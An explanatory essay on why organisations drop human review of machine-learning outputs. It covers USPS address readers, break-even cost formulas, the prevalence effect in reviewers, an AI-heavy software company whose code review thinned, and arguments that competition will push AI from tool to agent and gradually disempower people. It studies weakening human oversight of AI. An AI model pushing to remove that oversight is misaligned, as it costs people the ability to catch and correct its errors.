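# The pressure to remove human supervision from machine learning in large data-processing systems

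## How people and machine learning share the work in a data pipeline

A data pipeline is a fixed series of steps that takes each item of data from intake to a recorded result or an action. An item might be a journal article, an X-ray, a post on a social network or an insurance claim. Libraries, hospitals, internet companies, insurers and armies all run pipelines that take in more items than their staff can read. Many have added machine learning, which is software that engineers fit to a large set of past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The software usually arrives as an aid to the staff. Later the organisation often lets some of its outputs take effect before anyone has looked at them, because checking each one takes time and money, and in some pipelines because there are too few people to do it. But the people who checked the outputs also caught errors, so the change affects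 safety as well as cost.

The United States Postal Service (USPS) went through much of this decades ago with a fairly harmless task, reading addresses, and published many of the numbers. Its earliest reading machines may not count as machine learning today, but USPS divided the work between them and its staff in a way that later pipelines still follow.

### Reading addresses at the US Postal Service

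A sorting machine needs a code for each letter's destination, and for a long time people supplied it. The standard letter sorter of the 1960s and 1970s had a staff of 17, who read envelopes, keyed in ZIP codes (the US postal codes) and sorted about 30,000 letters an hour. In 1982 USPS installed its first single-line optical character reader, which read the line with the city, state and ZIP code and printed a barcode on the envelope. Every later machine only had to read the barcode. By 2003 a barcode sorter could handle up to 34,650 letters an hour with two people, one to load it and one to empty it. USPS's *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003) gives these figures and also reports that the early readers could not decipher most handwriting.

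USPS turned to remote barcoding for those letters. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the start to 1991, at two contractor-run test sites. When the reader failed on an envelope, the equipment captured an image of it and put an identification tag on its back. The image went to a remote encoding centre, where an employee called a keyer viewed it on a screen and typed enough of the address to produce a barcode. The barcode then went back to the plant, where a machine used the tag to match it to the envelope.

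USPS opened the first of its own centres in Salt Lake City in 1994 and had 55 of them by the late 1990s. USPS reported in 2003 that the system, at its peak, processed 24 billion images a year with 32,000 employees. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) gives a figure of 19 billion images for 1997. Both figures may be right, because USPS did not say which year the peak was.

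The electronic readers then improved quickly. In 1997 they resolved less than 2% of handwritten addresses. New handwriting software went into service just before Christmas that year, and by the middle of 1999 the share was about 53%, according to *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999). By 2003 it was about 80%, and USPS had closed 35 of the 55 centres in three years. By 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre was left. Better reading explains most of the early closures. Over the whole period, a second cause was that people came to send far fewer handwritten letters, which USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) mentions alongside better reading.

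The last centre still has plenty to do. The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, found it hiring.

| Year | Centres | Images sent to keyers | Staff | Share that machines could read | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | no figure | under 2% of handwritten addresses | The Salt Lake Tribune; USPS |
| 2003 | 20 | 6 billion a year | 11,000 | about 80% of handwritten addresses, over 87% of all | USPS |
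| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | over 1,600 | 99% of letters, about 80% of packages | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million a day (about 1.1 billion a year) | about 870 | no figure | The Postal Record |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million a day (about 0.8 billion a year) | over 730 | about 99% of addresses | USPS |

John Rapp, a USPS vice president, told Mayer in 1999 that the centres were planned to be temporary, though he added that there could always be some mail that computers cannot read, which has been true so far. According to local press reports in 1994, the Salt Lake City centre would last ten years, but it celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. Even one percent of such a large volume of mail is a lot of work, and the centre also took on parcels, change-of-address forms and customs declarations, which the machines read less well. Barbara Batin, the centre's manager, told The Postal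 Record that the machine handled the easier mail and left her keyers with images that needed a little more time. The keyers now also tag images for artificial intelligence, which presumably helps to train the readers that will reduce the number of images sent to them.

Another solution was to change the mail. Batin recalled that visitors from Canada Post looked at the method and decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. USPS changed some of its mail by offering discounts, and customers put the barcodes on about 61% of letters themselves in 2001, according to USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001).

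### Where people sit, and what counts as autonomy

People can occupy several positions in a pipeline, and most large pipelines use more than one of them:

- Doing the task. The 17 operators of the old sorter read every envelope themselves.
- Approving each output. The machine proposes an answer, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
- Handling exceptions. The machine settles the items it can and passes on the rest, as the address readers did with the keyers.
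- Hearing appeals. Someone whom a result has affected objects, and a person looks at the item again.
- Auditing samples. People re-check a random set of finished items, called an audit sample, to measure how often the pipeline gets them wrong.

A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve each machine output before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* is a person who watches the machine act by itself and can step in or correct the result afterwards. An *autonomous component* is any part of the pipeline whose outputs take effect without a person approving them first, whether or not anyone is watching.

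By these definitions, the keyers were never in the loop for letters that the machine could read. The optical reader of 1982 was already an autonomous component, because it printed its barcode and the letter moved on. After 1997 the share of mail handled this way grew, as each software release moved more handwritten letters from the keyers' queue into the part of the stream that no one looked at. USPS never had to decide to remove a human check on the machine's reading of handwriting, because there had never been one. A pipeline can become almost fully automatic through such gradual changes, with no single switchover.

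Autonomy is also a property of each step in a pipeline rather than of the pipeline as a whole. Software reads an address in two steps, for instance. It first finds the destination address among everything written on the envelope, and then deciphers it. If it picks the wrong block of text, the letter goes back to the sender, however well it deciphers the words. Some steps are only partly automated. USPS's *Postal Operations*, its account of 2002, describes how the system showed keyers whatever part of the address the computer had read, so that they often needed only a few keystrokes to complete it.

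Approval also comes in degrees, depending on how many seconds the reviewer has, whether she sees the original item or only the machine's answer, whether doing nothing counts as approval, and whether anyone can undo the result later. Two organisations that both report having a human in the loop can differ on all four.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Whether the machine handles an item or passes it to a person usually depends on a trained classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of a set of categories. Engineers give it many examples with the right answers attached and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers well. For a new item, it then produces a score for each possible answer, often between 0 and 1. A high score means that the item resembles past examples for which that answer was right.

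The organisation picks a confidence threshold. The pipeline accepts the best answer if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise sends the item to a person. The review share is the fraction of items that people check.

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are spam. A false positive is a good message that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Precision is the share of the messages marked as spam that actually are spam, and recall is the share of all the spam that the filter catches. The numbers below are invented and count only the messages that the filter classifies without human review.

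| Confidence threshold | Messages sent to people | Spam correctly caught | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) | 800 | 100 | 200 | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 (10%) | 720 | 30 | 40 | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.99 | 3,000 (30%) | 594 | 6 | 6 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the middle row, precision is 720 out of the 750 messages that the filter called spam, and recall is 720 out of the 760 spam messages that it settled. As the review share rises down the table, the errors fall from 300 to 70 to 12. The first 1,000 reviews catch 230 wrong answers and the next 2,000 only 58, because the machine's mistakes cluster where its scores are low. That is why organisations tend to keep human review for the doubtful items and drop it for the rest. The last 12 errors have high scores, so no reviewer sees them at any threshold shown here, and only an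 appeal or an audit can reveal them. An organisation that minds losing good mail more than receiving spam can also set a stricter threshold for "spam" than for "not spam".

The corresponding measures for address readers are the encode rate, which is the share of images for which the machine produces a code, and the error rate, which is the share of those codes that are wrong. The two are easy to confuse. *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) reported a software vendor's statement that the technology was accurate 30 to 40% of the time on handwritten addresses. This was almost certainly an encode rate, because a reader that printed the wrong barcode on most of the envelopes it handled would have done more harm than good.

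A supplier paid only for its encode rate can easily earn more by accepting weaker readings. USPS seems to have anticipated this. Its *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Request* (2001), an investment case that its board approved, provided for paying the supplier for each percentage point gained as the share of letters finished by machines rose from 85.2% towards a target of 93.2%. But the contract would bar any rise in the error rate, and the supplier would earn extra for every tenth of a point by which it fell. The goal was an error rate below 2%. With 43.3 billion letters a year going through the readers, a rate of 2% would still mean about 800 million wrong barcodes a year. A post office can tolerate this because most wrong barcodes end in delay and extra handling, but the same rate would be much more serious in a pipeline that decides on medical treatment.

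An organisation also needs people to measure its error rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, by Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, describes how USPS and researchers at Buffalo planned to do this for handwriting. They would collect a million handwritten images from 120 sites, draw 100,000 at random, and have people determine the correct code for each. Their tools let two people read the same image separately and a third resolve any disagreement. They called this work extremely expensive, and to save time they sometimes ran the recognition system first and had a person verify or correct its answer.

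That shortcut can make the audit overstate the machine's accuracy, because a checker who starts from the machine's reading may miss some of its mistakes. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. It also weakens ordinary review. In the spam example, the total of 70 errors in the middle row is correct only if people fix all 230 wrong answers among the messages they check. If they see the machine's answer first and accept half of the wrong ones, 115 more errors survive, for a total of 185, but the review share in the organisation's records is still 10%.

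### Why volume can grow

People process items one at a time, so the hours of work grow in proportion to the number of items. USPS estimated in 2001 that a keyer processed 605 images an hour at a labour cost of $18.73 an hour, or about three cents an image. Keying all 43.3 billion letters would have taken about 72 million hours a year, or some 40,000 people working full time. Practice and better screens help only a little. By 2022 the average in Salt Lake City was 879 images an hour, or roughly four seconds each. That is a gain of less than 50% over two decades, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

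Most of the cost of software comes before it processes its first item. Engineers develop an improvement once and then copy it to every site, here to 255 remote computer readers and more than a thousand optical readers. Development would have cost about the same for half or twice as many letters. USPS expected the planned rise of eight percentage points to remove about 4.9 million hours of keying a year and to save $92.5 million in 2005, its first full year.

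"Trained once" is a simplification. More mail needs more processors. Lawson and colleagues pointed out that new addresses appear and ZIP codes change, so a code that was right last year can be wrong now. Somebody has to keep the databases current and repeat the tests. But these costs grow much more slowly than the number of items. USPS wrote in its 2003 paper that it could not have handled the previous year's nearly 203 billion pieces of mail without automation.

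As machines do more of the work, the remaining human work takes up a larger share of the budget. In 2001 staff processed only about 8% of letters by hand, but according to USPS those letters accounted for half the labour cost of letter processing. A manager looking for savings will start with that 8%. Whether removing people from it saves money depends on the cost of a review and the cost of the errors that would occur without one.

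## When it pays to drop the human check

### The break-even rule

A manager who has to decide whether people should check a machine's outputs can compare two costs for each item. If nobody checks, the expected loss is p·L, where p is the chance that the machine is wrong and L is the loss from an error that nobody catches. If someone does check, the organisation pays c for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. It may also suffer some new ones, because reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes an error, f the chance that she spoils a right answer, and M the loss when she does. The expected cost with review is then c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M, and review pays when

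p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M > c

The first term is the loss the review prevents, and the second is the damage it does. Solving for p gives a break-even error rate of (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M). Only items more likely than this to be wrong are worth reviewing. If reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, the break-even rate simplifies to c / (d·L).

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality control, proposed a version of this rule in 1986 for deciding whether factories should inspect incoming parts. As Baudin (2017) presents it, a factory should inspect nothing if the share of defective parts is below the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and should inspect everything otherwise. This is the rule above with perfect inspectors (d = 1 and f = 0). A machine learning pipeline can do better by choosing which items to inspect, because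 the classifier's score gives a separate estimate of p for each item.

The rule helps explain what the US Postal Service did. Keying cost about three cents an image and the machine error rate was 2%, so even if keyers caught every mistake, having them check every reading would save money only if a wrong barcode cost more than about $1.50.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs, because that depends on whether the doubtful items can be told apart from the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

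### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm processes one million items a day. A review takes one minute and reviewers earn $30 an hour, so c is $0.50. The machine costs $0.001 per item. If people review everything, the firm needs about 2,100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts and pays them $500,000 a day. If the machine processes every item and people review 5%, the firm pays $1,000 for the machine and $25,000 for the reviewers, or $26,000 a day in all.

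Suppose also that an uncaught error costs $20, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors and never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The break-even error rate is then 0.50 / (0.8 × 20), or about 3.1%. The table shows how this rate changes as the assumptions vary, one at a time except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80% | 5.0% |
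| Reviewers spoil 2% of right answers, at $20 each | 5.5% |
| Wages double to $60 an hour | 6.3% |
| Waiting for the review costs $1 an item | 9.4% |
| The firm bears only a quarter of the loss from an error | 12.5% |
| Reviewers catch 50% and the firm bears a quarter of the loss | 20.0% |

Every change in the table raises the error rate that the firm will tolerate before it pays for a human check, without improving the machine.

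If reviewers wrongly change 2% of right answers, as in the third row, review does more harm than good for any item with less than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong, even when the review is free.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious pressure to drop human review comes from better models. Suppose a firm cannot tell which items are doubtful, and each review costs 50 cents. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, a review prevents 64 cents of losses on average, so the firm should review every item. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, a review prevents only 16 cents of losses on average, and the firm should stop reviewing.

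Now suppose the lower costs lead the firm to process twenty times as many items. The machine's errors rise from 40,000 a day to 200,000, even though its error rate is a quarter of what it was. Uncaught errors rise much more, from 8,000 to 200,000, because reviewers used to catch four out of five. The total cost per item, counting each uncaught error at $20, still drops from 66 cents to 20 cents, so the firm made the right decision by its own accounts. Whether the decision is good for everyone else depends on how much good the extra 19 million items do and on who suffers the errors.

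The rule does not depend on volume. If a review is worth 50 cents for one item, it is worth 50 cents for each of twenty million similar items. In practice, though, budgets and staff do not grow as fast as volume. Reviewing all twenty million items would cost $10 million a day and take about 42,000 people. If the firm sticks to $26,000, the machine costs $20,000 and the remaining $6,000 pays for 12,000 reviews, or 0.06% of the items. Each review then also keeps the reviewer from checking another item that may need it more.

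Those 12,000 reviews are still worth having, mainly as a measurement. At a 1% error rate, a random sample of that size would contain about 120 errors, of which the reviewers would fix 96. The other 199,900 errors would remain, but the sample is large enough to estimate how often the machine fails. It may also expose a fault that affects thousands of items, which engineers can then fix once. The rule leaves out this benefit because it is applied to each item separately.

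An organisation can also give reviewers less time per item instead of reviewing fewer items, and then d falls. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that point, some items go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less often valid. The organisation may not notice such a decline, because it only sees the errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers become careless, they record fewer errors, and the machine appears to have improved.

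Hiring more people postpones the problem. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load always overtakes capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed staff delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers to restrict what comes in, and mentions that the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. His model is theoretical and he has not calibrated it. It also applies only where outsiders can submit as much as they like, as they can at a patent office but mostly cannot at a hospital.

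Wages and delay both affect c. Delay is easy to underestimate because an item that takes a minute to review may first wait in a queue for days. If that wait loses the firm a dollar of business per item, the true cost of the review rises from $0.50 to $1.50. In some tasks the answer is useless by the time anyone approves it, so review isn't worthwhile at any wage.

The largest change in the table comes from losses that fall on other people. An organisation counts only its own part of L. A customer who wrongly loses an account, or a patient who wrongly loses cover, bears the rest unless a court, a regulator or lost business shifts it back to the organisation. In the example, a firm that bears a quarter of the loss will not review items with an 8% chance of error. Reviewing such an item would cost 50 cents and save $1.28, but only 32 cents of the saving would go to the firm. When the chance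 of error is between 3.1% and 12.5%, the firm saves money by dropping a check that is worth its cost to society as a whole. If a single notorious error would hurt the firm more than it would hurt the victim, the firm may instead review too much.

Liability may give a firm in this position another reason to keep reviewers. Naito recalls Elish's description of the human in the loop as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A three-second review catches few errors, but it may move liability from the firm to the reviewer. This is nominal review, a human check that exists on paper but is too fast or too deferential to catch errors. It can satisfy the firm's version of the rule while d is close to zero.

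Competition increases the pressure to drop the human check. Suppose two firms have machines that are wrong 4% of the time, and each firm bears a quarter of the losses from its errors. The firm that reviews every item pays about 54 cents an item, and the firm that reviews nothing pays about 20 cents. If customers cannot see the difference in quality, the second firm can undercut the first by up to 34 cents and take its business. Yet when everyone's losses are counted, the total cost is 66 cents an item with review and 80 cents without it. The firm that reviews can survive if its customers can observe quality and will pay for it, or if the law requires both firms to do the same check.

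### How hard to check, and when to stop

The rule so far assumes that every review takes one minute, but reviewers can also decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calculates how long they should. He uses a formula from search theory: if an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. He then looks for the checking time that minimises the total expected minutes of work, including the time later spent on missed errors.

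In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A sensible reviewer checks for longer when the machine is worse, and stops when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to 0.85%. As a result, 0.85% of the drafts that get through are faulty, whether the machine errs 2% of the time or 20%. A better machine makes the work faster but the results no more accurate, until it is so good that checking stops. Quality stays exactly constant only under this search formula. Lijo finds that it drifts under other assumptions, but the direction of the next result stays the same.

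That result concerns reviewers who trust the machine too much. If a reviewer believes that the machine errs a tenth as often as it really does, and the machine is bad enough that she still checks a little, she saves about 12 minutes a task, but the extra errors turn that into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. The manager sees the saving straight away and may never see the loss. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers checking figures in company briefs. When he told them that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he told them the truth. He cautions that this is not direct evidence about people.

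An organisation must check the machine's work to learn p before it can decide to stop checking. Lijo uses a standard result that one can be 95% confident the error rate is below a threshold after about three divided by that threshold in audits, if none finds an error. For his 0.85% that means 352 drafts. For the invented firm's 3.1% it means 95 items. That is a small sample, but a machine with a true error rate of 1% would fail the test more often than not, so the firm would do better with a larger sample that tolerates a few errors. The more an error costs, the more audits are needed to justify dropping the check. If an error cost $20,000 instead of $20, the threshold would fall to about 0.003% and the firm would need some 96,000 clean audits.

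### Why people miss rare errors

The example kept d at 80% while the machine improved. In practice d would fall, because people get worse at finding things as those things become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images, similar to luggage X-rays, for a tool. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. The gap was even larger in a computer game in which players screen baggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items may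 also have been harder to recognise, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe avoided this problem by showing experienced readers of mammograms the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common.

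People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they decide differently, since their eyesight and knowledge stay the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which rarity shifts two thresholds, so people want more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) also links the misses to drifting thoughts, in an experiment with 60 people.

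Some researchers think the effect is partly an artefact of haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reported that people often press "no target" too quickly, and that misses fall sharply if they can take back an answer. If so, an undo button would prevent many misses. Later researchers found remedies less effective, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried several manipulations, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that improved detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes, so both d and f in the rule increased.

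Having several people vote does not necessarily help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed students' judgements of whether white blood cells were cancerous in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting cancels out errors only if each voter is right more often than not. The bias pushed all the students in the same direction, so adding more of them made a wrong majority vote more likely. On a commercial labelling platform, the same researchers found that workers missed fewer of the rare cases in the real stream when half of the practice items on which they got feedback were positive, instead of a fifth.

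For a person reviewing a machine's outputs, the rare target is the machine's mistake. Suppose the machine's error rate, p, falls from 4% to 1%, and the share of errors the reviewer catches, d, falls from 80% to 50% as a result. The loss that a review prevents in the worked example then falls from 64 cents to 10 cents, instead of the 16 cents it would be if d had stayed at 80%. A better machine therefore weakens the case for the reviewer in two ways, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. It is uncertain how well the laboratory numbers apply to reviewing machine outputs, because most of these experiments had people searching pictures unaided. Caruso and colleagues also describe several recent tasks in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback on each answer, and many reviewers get hardly any.

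Direct evidence on reviewers is more limited, and it is not reassuring. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the messages caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. With d at 30%, the break-even error rate in the worked example rises from 3.1% to 8.3%. A better interface may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

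In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, observed that designers generally automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whom they often consider the unreliable part of the system. As Naito summarises it, the operator is left with the work that least suits people, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. The operator also loses the practice that taught her how the process behaved, because she no longer runs it every day and takes over only when something is already wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the largest investment in training operators, which could offset some of the savings from employing fewer of them.

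Bainbridge wrote about control rooms, where operators must respond to a failure within minutes. A reviewer in a data pipeline usually has more time and can look at each item afresh. But reviewers lose practice too, which makes dropping the check hard to reverse. Once the experienced reviewers have left, a firm whose error rate rises cannot restore the old d just by paying the old c.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

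*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common assumption that a machine's answer checked by a person must be better than the machine's answer alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results measured on different scales, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

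On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks, both from the same earlier experiment, show how this happens:

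| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

In both cases, people saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. On hotel reviews, accuracy fell by four points, so people must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the left side of the break-even rule is negative, and the human check is not worth having even if it is free. On bird images, the same arrangement with an equally accurate AI raised accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

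The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. AI agents did almost all the work of the second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. It would be unwise to rely on the exact figures, but they agree with those of the earlier review, which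 people compiled by hand.

These findings are probably the best evidence that dropping a human check can improve accuracy, but they do not cover everything a check is for. The experiments measured average performance on tasks that researchers chose, mostly with nothing at stake, and an average gives a harmless slip the same weight as a disaster. A reviewer who is worse than the machine overall may still catch the few absurd mistakes that no person would make. More than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis also left the final decision to people, which may be the worst way to use a person who is less accurate than the machine. Most of these experiments did not test giving people only the items where they are better than the machine, as a good confidence threshold does.

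### A software company that outgrew its reviewers

Software development is one pipeline where a sudden growth in intake has been measured. Programmers submit each change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which a colleague customarily reads before it is merged. AI tools now write much of the code, so the number of pull requests can rise without any more people to read them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company through this change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of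 pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

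The load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. In the terms used here, the company lowered its review share, and part of the remaining review may have become nominal. The total number of requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed requests grew about ninefold. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically. Nobody had announced at the start that the goal of doubling output would mean less human review, and the company's chosen measure did not capture the reduction.

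He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden decline in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This fits the view that much of the old review was not worth the effort. But the researchers point out that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that works today but is hard to maintain later. Those problems would take longer than the study to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable site, with unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases.

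Code is also a favourable subject because programmers can run automatic tests on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that errors in code tend to surface quickly. In law, by contrast, checking an answer takes a qualified person. A firm that drops human review of code still has its tests, but most of the pipelines in the following sections have no equivalent.

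Other evidence suggests that the company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public codebases for AI research and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share of requests with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. The decline was far from universal, though, and requests with no sign of AI kept a review rate of around 80%. Using AI to review code as well may not relieve the remaining human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. Interviews suggested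 that teams adopt AI review because they are overloaded.

### Competition and the value of judgement

People have long disagreed about whether humans will keep a place in such pipelines. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made an early and influential argument that they will not. He was responding to the proposal that developers should stay safe by building only "tool AIs", which advise a person who then acts. Branwen argued that users would turn these into "agent AIs", which act by themselves, because a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive. He also argued that a system that chooses its own actions can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run, so it should become more capable than one that waits for instructions. On this view, c stays high while p falls, and p falls fastest for those who have already removed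 the human check.

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An organisation that replaces people for sound reasons weakens that dependence slightly. If nearly all organisations do so, people lose the leverage they would need to insist on keeping a say. This can happen without any machine rebelling, and each replacement can pass the break-even test of the organisation that makes it.

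Both arguments need strong assumptions. Branwen's assumes that rivals are free to drop the check, and that the resulting errors do not cost them more than dropping it saves. An airline that crashed more often than its competitors would soon lose customers even if its fares were lower. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will come to do almost all human work at a competitive cost, and that governments and voters will not coordinate in time to stop the slide. The arithmetic of rival firms above supports the direction of the argument where customers cannot see quality and others bear the losses, but it gives no reason to expect the same result everywhere.

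In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction, meaning filling in missing information. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the things they use alongside it become more valuable, as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar. They see judgement, the work of deciding how much each outcome matters, as the important complement to prediction. In the break-even rule, the machine supplies the answer and an estimate of p, but someone still has to set L and M by deciding, for example, how bad it is to pay a false claim compared with refusing an honest one.

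This assumes that judgement stays separate from prediction and that people keep supplying it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can learn to predict human judgement too, if it sees enough of people's decisions. Judgement can also become more valuable while fewer people are employed to exercise it. A committee can set L and M once, write them into a threshold, and apply it to twenty million items a day without any reviewers. So the optimistic argument supports a human check on each item only where the stakes differ from case to case in ways that nobody can write down beforehand.

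The evidence from the software company partly supports each side. He and colleagues concluded that human attention and judgement had become the bottleneck, much as Agrawal and colleagues would predict, and the total number of reviews with a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds on the study's figures. But the number of pull requests rose threefold, and the company mostly dealt with the bottleneck by letting work bypass human review.

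## Indexing medical research at the US National Library of Medicine

Like the software company, the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) received more work each year than its people could process. It moved to automatic processing over two decades, and librarians elsewhere have since measured some of the effects.

NLM maintains MEDLINE, a database of articles from medical journals. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, reports that it held over 32 million records in 2024, of which 912,000 were new that year. Most people search it through PubMed, NLM's free website. Sawyer (2024), in *NLM Office Hours*, reported that PubMed had 3.5 million users each weekday and 5.5 million searches a day.

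### What the indexers did

A MEDLINE record holds an article's title, its journal, usually its abstract, and a set of subject headings. The headings come from a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which had 30,764 headings in 2024, according to the National Library of Medicine. For most of MEDLINE's history, indexers chose the headings. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) describes how an indexer went through the full text of an article and assigned headings for its central concepts and any other topics discussed at some length. The indexer also had to add check tags, which are headings for basic facts such as the species, sex and age group of the subjects.

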